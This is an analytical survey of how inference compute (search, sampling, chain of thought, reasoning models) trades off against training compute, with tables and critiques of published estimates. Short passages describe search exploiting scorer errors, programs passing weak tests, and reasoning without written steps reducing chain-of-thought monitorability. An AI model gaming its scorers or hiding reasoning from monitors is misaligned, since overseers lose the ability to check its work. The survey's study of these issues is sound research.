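Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared the two on 500 MATH questions, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model and a scorer fine-tuned from it. They first trained the scorer on human labels of GPT-4's solutions, but its errors showed even when they simply sampled several answers and took the top-scoring one, probably because PaLM's solutions looked different from GPT-4's. They then switched to the automatic labels.

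With small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than choosing the best of several complete answers. With budgets approaching 256 answers, this advantage disappeared and beam search often did worse. A third method, lookahead search, generates up to three more steps before scoring each candidate. It generally did worst for the same compute, although looking ahead should have made its scores more accurate.

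The average hides large differences between questions. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the model's success rate. Beam search became less accurate as its budget grew on the two easiest groups, but it consistently beat sampling on the third and fourth. No method helped much on the hardest group. Choosing the better method for each group almost matched the accuracy of sampling while using a quarter of the compute, for instance 16 answers instead of 64. This comparison excludes the compute used to sort the questions, which took 2,048 answers per question, eight times the largest search budget.

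### Against a model 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues also asked whether a developer should spend extra compute on a larger model or on more inference with the smaller one. They assumed that both models train on the same text, so a model with M times the parameters takes M times the compute both in training and for each token of an answer. If the developer keeps the small model and spends the difference on inference, the small model can use

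M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal inference compute. R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on, and the 3 comes from the 6N operations per token in training and 2N in inference. When R is small, the large model's training cost is spread over few answers, so the small model gets a generous budget for each.

They used three values of R and M = 14, which is 1.15 orders of magnitude of training compute. The last column gives the exchange rate, calculated for the case where the two models score the same.

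| R | Normal lifetime inference compute, relative to training | Answers the small model can draw | Exchange rate at equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5% | 258 | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 26% | 63 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 7.3 times | 16 | 0.05 |

At the lowest ratio, the small model was generally better on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on the fourth group. At the highest ratio, where it could draw only about 16 answers, it was still better on easy questions, but the larger model was better on harder ones. On the hardest group, more training was usually better whatever the ratio. The exchange rate can therefore be close to zero for questions that a model nearly always gets right, but no budget in the experiment was enough for the hardest ones.

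Several choices favoured the small model. The larger model gave a single answer without search, and the small model's method for each group was chosen with knowledge of which answers were correct. The budgets also leave out the compute used for scoring. Including it for a scorer the same size as the small model would roughly halve the answer counts in the table.

### A 7-billion-parameter model against a 34-billion one

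In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested two sizes of Llemma, an open mathematics model. They found that Monte Carlo tree search, the standard method in board games, did worse than plain sampling at every budget. The search generated many continuations only to estimate the value of a step, and it left many solutions unfinished.

Their own method, REBASE, divides a fixed number of continuations among the partial solutions in proportion to exp(score/0.1). If four partial solutions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and there are 16 continuations to allocate, they get 11, 4, 1 and 0. Weak candidates therefore get few or no continuations, but one that scores slightly below the best still gets some, whereas beam search might drop it.

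With the 7-billion-parameter model, REBASE scored 46.8 per cent with 32 solutions, compared with 45.5 per cent for 256 independent samples, and used about a seventh of the compute. Its advantage came from the harder problems and was negligible on the easy ones. On MBPP's programming tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REBASE's lead over sampling also shrank with scale, from 6.6 points with 8 samples to 2.4 with 64.

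The abstract states that the 7-billion-parameter model with REBASE outperforms the 34-billion-parameter model across all tested inference strategies. The published tables don't support this, because the larger model reaches 49.2 per cent when it also uses REBASE. All the experiments used a 34-billion-parameter scorer, but the operation counts evidently leave it out, since they are the same for methods that use it and methods that don't. The last column below adds the scorer's operations, assuming that it reads each token once.

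| Model and method | Solutions | MATH score | Operations as published | With scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, majority vote | 32 | 41.0% | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 34B, majority vote | 8 | 39.9% | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 7B, REBASE | 32 | 46.8% | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 8.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 34B, weighted vote | 64 | 46.7% | 12 × 10¹⁴ | 24 × 10¹⁴ |
| 34B, REBASE | 8 | 42.9% | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 34B, REBASE | 32 | 49.2% | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 14 × 10¹⁴ |

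By the published counts, the small model with REBASE matches the large model's weighted vote with an eighth of the compute. With scoring included, it needs about a third. Including scoring also removes its advantage over the large model with REBASE, since 46.8 per cent for 8.7 × 10¹⁴ operations lies almost exactly on a line between the large model's two results (on a logarithmic scale of compute). The small model also does not replace the training of a 34-billion-parameter model if it needs one to score its steps. With majority voting, which uses no scorer, the small model is only slightly ahead.

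*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a far larger gap. In its experiments, choosing the inference method to suit the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the question let a 1-billion-parameter model outscore a 405-billion-parameter one on the MATH-500 problems. The ratio of 405 again compares only the models that write the answers, not the scorer.

### Why more search can hurt

As in repeated sampling, picking the highest-scoring candidates favours those that the scorer overrates, and a search does this at every step. Snell and colleagues found that heavy search sometimes produced solutions that their scorer rated highly even though they were padded with repetitive steps or were only one or two steps long. Stronger search finds more of the scorer's errors, which would explain why lookahead did worst.

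Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, worked out how many candidates are too many in a simple case. One candidate is correct and n − 1 are wrong. The correct one is better by Δ, and every score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The best-looking wrong candidate then gets a bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from luck alone. The bonus reaches Δ when

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

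The limit is 2 or 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is 2σ, and about 90 if Δ is 3σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows much more search. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes one correct candidate regardless of pool size, while larger pools usually contain more.

Dalal and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. When a trained step scorer guided the search, widening the beam from 1 to 4 raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When they instead used the model's confidence in its own text as the score, one model didn't improve and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points. Wider beams took too long to run, so they didn't find the width at which the trained scorer would stop helping.

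*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) did reach that point, measuring coverage with two 7-billion-parameter models. On MATH, search guided by one type of scorer fell behind repeated sampling at 4 finished solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches with that scorer, the program had generated a promising path at every stage but at some point discarded all of them. The comparison also favours search, because the program wrote about eight candidates per step for every solution it kept. At equal compute, sampling would overtake search sooner.

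Yu and colleagues found the largest losses on hard problems, where Snell and colleagues had found the largest gains. At least part of the difference comes from what they measured. Snell and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on the scorer's final choice even in plain sampling. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the chance that at least one of the system's answers is correct, which doesn't depend on that choice. Search can therefore improve the answer a system submits while reducing the chance that it has written a correct one.

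Tree search still has no clear advantage over sampling complete answers when newer models are used. Cinquin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching scorer on 23 sets of maths problems. Picking the best of 8 complete answers got 72.7 per cent right on average. Beam search reached at most 71.9 per cent and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2, and both generated considerably more text. The 8 answers included a correct one 79.8 per cent of the time, so the scorer limited accuracy. Its scores were also less reliable early in a solution, when a search's choices about what to discard matter most. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

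A better scorer might not be enough, because the search algorithm also matters. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search fails by dropping every path that starts with the right first step, even though the scorer makes no estimation errors. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), the performance of an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K levelled off and then declined as its budget grew, while a version that distributes its attempts differently kept improving.

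### Formal proof

Lean, the proof language with a mechanical checker, provides most of what tree search lacks in ordinary text. Each move is a tactic, a short command that transforms what remains to be proved. Lean rejects invalid tactics, computes the exact result of valid ones and confirms when the proof is complete. A learned scorer still decides where to search, and its mistakes can waste compute or cause the program to miss a proof, but they can't make it accept a false one.

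*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which is essentially AlphaZero for Lean, with a network of 3 billion parameters. Unlike a game tree, its search tree includes tactics that split a goal into several parts. The program has to prove every part, but when there are alternative tactics for a goal, only one has to succeed.

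The table gives the share of problems it solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (excluding geometry) and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Compute per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training on the problem, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
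| Extra training on the problem, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The first step multiplies search by 360 and adds 10 to 12 points, or a little over 4 for each tenfold increase. In the last two rows, the system generates many variants of the problem and trains on them before trying again, which could count as either training or inference. At 500 TPU-days per problem, 160 problems would use as much compute as the system's main reinforcement learning, which took about 80,000 TPU-days.

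Hubert and colleagues also tested versions from different stages of training, much as Jones did in Hex. Later versions needed far fewer rounds of search to reach the same solve rate. The final version solved about 30 per cent of the Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds, which earlier versions couldn't match even with vastly more search. Search can therefore replace only a limited amount of training, even with a perfect checker.

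Tree search has remained competitive in this field. *Aristotle* (2025), which combines Monte Carlo tree search over tactics with informal reasoning, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Working step by step can also keep proofs short. In a hand-picked example from *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025), one tactic replaced over 2,000 lines written by a model that produces whole proofs at once.

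Other systems write a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and revise it. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports that one of these solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition without running attempts in parallel, though it had a budget of about $1,000 for the most expensive problem. On another problem, revision succeeded within 5 rounds after 10 independent attempts had failed. *Compile to Compress* (2026) treats revision as a tree search in which each node is a whole proof, and the program chooses whether to start a new proof or revise any earlier failed one.

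Comparisons at equal budgets are rare. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) lists AlphaProof, Aristotle and several other systems, and notes that none isolates whether repairing proofs is a better use of a fixed budget than drawing more samples. Published costs can also mislead. *h1* (2026) averages cost over successful attempts only, as do the developers of AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system. This leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so a system that fails nine times in ten can look cheap.

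### Program discovery and training

Search for new programs has a similar advantage, since a computer can run each candidate and measure the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to modify the better ones, and tests every new version automatically. AlphaProof Nexus applies this kind of editing to proofs, changing only marked regions of each file. As with repeated sampling, heavy search can find faulty programs that pass a weak test.

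Developers can also use tree search in training and leave it out afterwards, as Ruoss and colleagues did in chess. *TreeRL* (2025) does this for language models. Its search produced more varied and more successful solutions than independent sampling with the same inference compute, and the branches showed which steps had raised the chance of success. The model then learned from those steps through reinforcement learning.

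## Chain of thought and reasoning models

A tree search needs a scorer to decide which partial solutions to continue. With chain of thought, the model writes one solution from beginning to end and does any checking or backtracking in the text. Developers can prompt a model to write out its steps, which requires no training but changes how the model answers as well as how many tokens it writes. They can also train a model to reason, usually by reinforcement learning, which adds to training compute. Letting a reasoning model write for longer changes only inference compute.

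Comparisons between a reasoning model and the ordinary model it came from usually mix the effects of the training and the longer answers. Most disagreement about chain of thought is over how to separate these effects.

### Why written steps help

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 96 in the case of GPT-3. Each layer can use results from lower layers, for the current token and earlier ones, but not from higher layers. If the model has to answer immediately, its longest sequence of dependent calculations is one pass through the layers, however hard the question is.

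Each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer. A result that took all 96 layers to compute can then be used in another full pass, and 200 tokens of reasoning extend the longest possible sequence of computation from 96 layers to about 19,000. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the written steps as a working memory.

Generating a 200-token chain of thought takes about as many operations as drawing 200 separate one-token answers, but only the chain lets later tokens build on earlier ones. Chain of thought therefore suits problems whose steps depend on each other, such as a long calculation, while repeated sampling suits problems that the model sometimes solves by luck. However, a mistake in an early step of the chain can make all the later steps wrong.

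### Prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues made the method widely known with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They placed eight example problems with written solutions before each question, and compared the results with those from similar prompts that gave only final answers. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the written steps raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from about 18 to 57 per cent. The 62-billion-parameter version rose from about 10 to 30 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter version didn't improve, because small models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense.

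The 62-billion-parameter model with written steps outscored the 540-billion-parameter model without them. Google trained both on roughly the same amount of text, so the compute-equivalent gain is at least 540/62, or 8.7. If the steps made answers 20 times longer, the smaller model used about 2.3 times as much inference compute as the larger one, and the exchange rate is at most 0.4. If they made answers 50 times longer, the exchange rate is at most 0.8.

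These rates are good because the baseline is weak, since the larger model had to answer multi-step problems without writing out its steps. Developers no longer use models that way for such problems. Once every model writes out its steps, comparisons can measure only the benefit of writing more steps or of training the model to write better ones.

### The o1 charts

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a maths competition. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute used to answer in the other. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from them.

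The slopes can still be compared. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), read each axis as covering almost exactly two orders of magnitude. A later version of the charts, reproduced in the preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, confirms this with relative numbers on the axes. With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, it rose from about 33 to 66 per cent, or roughly 17 points for each tenfold increase. Ten times the reinforcement learning compute therefore raised accuracy about as much as three times the inference compute.

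The charts don't provide absolute quantities. They don't show how many tokens o1 generated, or how large its reinforcement learning was relative to its pre-training. Pre-training is fixed in both charts, so they can't show how much total training compute inference can replace.

A straight line on such a chart also doesn't mean that the model reasons efficiently. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that repeated sampling produces S-shaped curves whose middle part looks just as straight, so we can't tell o1's scaling from brute force by the charts alone. The slopes can also be similar. When Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, its coverage rose from 27 per cent with one try to 83 per cent with 100, nearly the same climb as o1's. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force. One reason to agree is that the Llama figures are coverage,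 which counts a problem as solved if any try is correct, whereas o1's are accuracy.

### Epoch AI's tenfold estimate

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) is the fullest attempt to express the gains from reasoning as an equivalent amount of training compute. Ho and Berg asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, would have needed to match o1's scores.

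They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark score for a family of models, such as the GPT series. They then used this curve to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of each reasoning model over the ordinary model it probably came from. On GPQA Diamond, the gain of o1 over GPT-4o was about 9.

They repeated the calculation on MATH level 5, which contains competition problems, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of AIME. They paired GPT-4o with o1-preview, with o1 at medium and high reasoning settings, and with o3 at its high setting. They had no Mock AIME score for o1 at the high setting. They also paired Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more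 training compute than their counterparts, so counting that compute would lower a gain of 9 only to about 7.5.

The range is wide for several reasons:

- **The pairs are uncertain.** OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from 3.5 in more than its reasoning training.
- **The curves rest on few models.** Epoch AI couldn't fit one for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and it lacked compute estimates for Gemini. Some models may also have seen benchmark questions in training.
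- **Newer models in a family had better training methods as well as more compute.** The curve attributes the whole improvement to compute, which makes compute look more powerful than it is and the gain from reasoning look smaller.

The shape of the curve adds to the uncertainty, especially at high scores. On a standard S-curve between 0 and 100 per cent, going from 90 to 98 per cent takes as much extra compute as going from 50 to 84. For the largest gains, a model that matched them through extra training alone couldn't exist, because there isn't enough text to train it on.

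The tokens matter too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 2 to 3 times as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplies its output by a further 10 to 20. The total increase is 20- to 60-fold. If the models being compared were compute-optimal, the formula from the worked example, log m / log g − ½, gives these exchange rates:

| Compute-equivalent gain | Rate with 20 times the tokens | Rate with 60 times the tokens |
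|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The central estimate gives a rate of about 1, similar to the rate in Hex, but the gain includes the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and found that training and longer answers contributed about equally, which means a factor of about 3 each. Extended thinking alone therefore gives a gain of about 3 for 10 to 20 times as many tokens, an exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.1.

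### Which tasks benefit

Epoch AI had scores for both reasoning and non-reasoning models on a set of benchmarks. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them, and raised scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, where a model guesses the location of a photo, and on a test of creative writing. OpenAI also reportedly found little improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

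Maths may benefit more because its answers are easy to check, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. One exception to the pattern is AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on it, even though GPT-4.5 is larger and known for its writing. Still, most benchmark questions have checkable answers, so an average across benchmarks probably overstates the gain for other work.

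A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, is consistent with this. It found faster progress on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and maths. The fourth, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed steady progress. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

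### How much comes from longer answers

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord disputes the even split between training and inference. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain Epoch AI attributed to training came from extra tokens. Ord used the same data but drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths and extended it back to the length of the older model's answers. The gap between that line and the older model's score is the gain from training at equal length. Ord attributes the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

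| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The straight line is least reliable on Mock AIME, where the older model scores close to zero and the true curve must flatten. Ord reports that with an S-curve, the gain from training is still well below the gain from longer answers. All three rows depend on one pair of models, whose relationship Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

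Ord and Epoch AI disagree partly because they use different units. Ord divides up the gains in percentage points, whereas Epoch AI divides them up in orders of magnitude of compute. The two units are related by an S-curve, so a percentage point corresponds to a larger or smaller multiple of compute depending on where it falls on the curve.

The two causes also depend on each other, which is a harder problem. Ord says reinforcement learning taught the model to use up to 30 times as many tokens. The 28-point gain on MATH therefore required both the training and the tokens, but Ord's method attributes all of it to the tokens. Measuring the effect of longer answers without the training would require making Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 30 times as much. If it gained little, most of the 28 points would require the combination, and a developer couldn't get them by using more inference compute on a model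 without this training.

### Counting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so its compute counts as training compute, as it does under California's law. This made little difference for early reasoning models, because reinforcement learning added perhaps 1 per cent to the total. Once that share grows, it greatly affects the exchange rate between training and inference compute.

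According to the o1 charts, cutting reinforcement learning compute tenfold requires half an order of magnitude more inference compute to compensate. The saving in total training compute depends on reinforcement learning's share of that total. For a small cut, the exchange rate is 0.5 divided by that share, measured in orders of magnitude of extra inference per order of magnitude of total training compute saved.

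| Reinforcement learning as a share of training compute | Training compute saved by a tenfold cut | Exchange rate for a small cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 50 |
| 10% | 9% | 5 |
| 50% | 45% | 1 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.6 |

Developers of early reasoning models had no reason to save on reinforcement learning, since tripling the compute used for every answer would have saved less than 1 per cent of training compute. But in July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Using ten times as much compute for its reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute by 5.5 and improve the model about as much as tripling the tokens it generates per answer.

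Other charts from OpenAI roughly support the slope used in this table. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold, from the start of o1's curve to the end of o3's. That is 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reaches the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't published the amount, and GPT-5 could be more efficient for other reasons.

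Ord then combines these results with estimates for pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord treats that as equivalent to 1,000 times more inference compute, and therefore to a million times more reinforcement learning compute. The last figure is sensitive to the assumed exchange rate between training and inference. With Jones's coefficient of 1.2 for Hex, 100 times more training compute is equivalent to about 250 times more inference compute, or about 60,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The calculation also combines a rate from board games with a slope from a maths competition. Even the lower figure would be far too expensive for a developer that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

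There is also an argument against making this conversion at all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning on checkable answers among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". The case for converting is that a smaller model with this training can match a larger one without it, and a compute-equivalent gain requires nothing more. But the factor varies a lot between tasks, as the scores above show.

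Adding pretraining and post-training compute together can also hide differences between models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, on a smaller model. A reference curve based on total training compute would treat an operation in pretraining as equally useful to one in post-training.

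### Larger tasks and longer reasoning

Ord concluded that further progress would have to come mostly from longer and more expensive answers. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that models also use more tokens because they now take on larger tasks. Similarly, a person who works on a project for ten days costs more than one who works for a day, but the extra cost doesn't mean that the first person is thinking harder about the same problem.

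Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If a new model completes tasks twice as long for twice the compute, that fraction stays the same and the gain is sustainable. Inference scaling, in this sense, means spending a larger fraction of the human cost to succeed at a task. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It did not measure this, and its charts use invented data to illustrate the argument.

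The objection applies to rising token use across the industry, but not to Ord's split for Claude, where both models answered the same questions. An equal-performance curve compares different ways of doing the same task, so the extra tokens a model needs for a larger task are not a substitute for training.

### Pre-training since 2025

Ord's argument also assumed that pre-training had stalled. New data from OpenAI support this for the period Ord was describing but not for 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models at the end of pre-training, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence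 post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the loss graph is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. A change in tokenization after GPT-4 may also affect the comparison.

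The graph doesn't show how much compute the recent improvement took, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that he would like to see the same plot against training operations. Better methods and more compute both lower the loss, but only compute belongs on the training axis of an equal-performance curve.

The loss can't be the common measure here either, although it worked well for overtraining. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes that chain of thought doesn't change the loss, which depends only on predictions of existing text. Estimates for reasoning have to use benchmark scores, which is why Epoch AI's curves were so much less certain than the fits in the overtraining section.

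Comparing models with the same loss shows how much improvement comes from everything after pre-training. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) makes this comparison for open-weight reasoning models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, scores improved 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. The 52 per cent also includes gains from better post-training data and methods, so it is an upper limit on the contribution of longer reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure would hold for closed models.

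### When longer reasoning stops helping

Accuracy can't rise above 100 per cent, so every straight line on these charts has to flatten. On some tasks, accuracy falls as models reason for longer. Gema and colleagues studied this decline in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). Models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks when they reasoned for longer, so the researchers designed five tasks to bring out failures. They counted a change as a trend only if accuracy moved by more than 2 per cent and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

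Some of the tasks are simple questions with distractions. A question might mention an apple and an orange, add an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit, and ask how many pieces of fruit there are. Claude models were more likely to be distracted by the irrelevant detail when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better but were more likely to treat a question as a famous problem that it only resembled. On tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones, longer reasoning mostly did not reduce performance. Training compute and inference compute therefore seem to cause different failures, which makes it harder to express one as an amount of the other.

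The decline may depend on how developers train a model. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that the accuracy of a model that answers questions about sound collapsed as it reasoned for longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made the results erratic. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, but the model reached it at only 35 to 40 tokens, so the range over which longer reasoning helped was very short.

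Recent language models have several reasoning settings, so users can vary inference compute without changing the model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GLM-5.2* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 on an index of benchmark results at both its highest setting and the one below. The index is an average rounded to whole points, so some tasks could still benefit from the highest setting, but on typical questions the model appears to gain little from more inference compute.

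A newer model may also use fewer tokens without costing less per task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, both at their highest settings. Astra scored 7 points higher with a third of the tokens, but each task cost $7.09, about 15 per cent more, so each token cost about 3.5 times as much. If prices roughly track operations, the two models used similar amounts of compute per task, and a chart of scores against tokens would show a threefold saving in compute that didn't exist. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to compute.

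### Reasoning without written steps

Better pre-training can also replace written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems when they have to answer without a chain of thought. Models with a lower loss at the end of pre-training did better, and some changes to the architecture also helped. A strong model can do some work in one pass through its layers that a weaker model needs written steps to do.

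This implies that the value of a chain of thought of a given length changes as models improve. On easy problems, a better model needs fewer tokens or none, so extra reasoning replaces less training compute. On harder problems, written steps may start to help, as they did with the larger versions of PaLM. An exchange rate measured on one generation of models and one benchmark may not apply to others.

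draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that a lower loss goes with more ability to solve problems without written steps, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes each token through the same layers several times. Such a model adds dependent steps without writing anything. It also breaks the rule of 2N operations per token, because it uses each parameter more than once, so a count of tokens would miss much of its inference compute.

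Developers have a safety reason to prefer written steps, because people and other programs can read them to check for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* studied how the ease of such checks changes with reasoning length, reinforcement learning and pre-training. It found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model's behaviour is easier to monitor. However, the smaller model then uses more total inference compute for each answer.

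## The published syntheses compared

Estimates for single techniques are hard to compare because they come from different tasks, models and units. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) for Epoch AI, puts five techniques on one scale: overtraining, pruning, Monte Carlo tree search, repeated sampling and chain of thought. Most later comparisons cite its figures.

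### How Epoch AI built its table

For each technique with enough data, Villalobos and Atkinson drew curves of equal performance. They defined the technique's span as the part of these curves where saving 1 per cent of either training or inference compute takes less than 6 per cent more of the other.

For overtraining, the span is 1.2 orders of magnitude of training compute and 0.7 of inference compute. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives similar spans of 1.2 and 0.8. With their exponents, the model at the 6-to-1 limit is about 6.4 times smaller than the compute-optimal one and needs 16 times as much training compute. The corrected exponents from *Chinchilla Scaling* give 1.0 and 0.7.

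The choice of limit affects the training span more than the exponents do. If both exponents are 0.34, a limit of 3 to 1 gives a training span of 0.6 orders of magnitude, and a limit of 10 to 1 gives 1.5. Villalobos and Atkinson expect scale to have no effect, which agrees with Gadre and colleagues' experiments.

They also give a more generous example, in which a developer matches Chinchilla with a tenth of its inference compute by using 100 times the training compute. Under the corrected formula this is impossible, because a model can't match a compute-optimal one more than 6.8 times its size, however much text it is trained on.

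The figures for Monte Carlo tree search come from Jones's experiments with Hex. The span is 1.6 orders of magnitude for both training and inference compute, although Jones varied search over 2.7 orders. The 6-to-1 limit may explain the difference, because it cuts off the flat ends of Jones's S-shaped curves. A perfect Hex player can't gain anything from more search, and Villalobos and Atkinson say the span suddenly shrinks towards zero as a model approaches perfect performance.

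Pruning spans about one order of magnitude in both training and inference compute. With each tenfold increase in training compute, its inference span grows by only about 0.08 orders, while the orders of inference compute saved per extra order of training compute rise by about 0.5.

Repeated sampling has two rows, and the one for expensive verification applies to AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes thousands of programs for each competition problem and submits ten. In that row, the tradeoff spans one order of magnitude of training compute and 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute, and the span does not change with scale.

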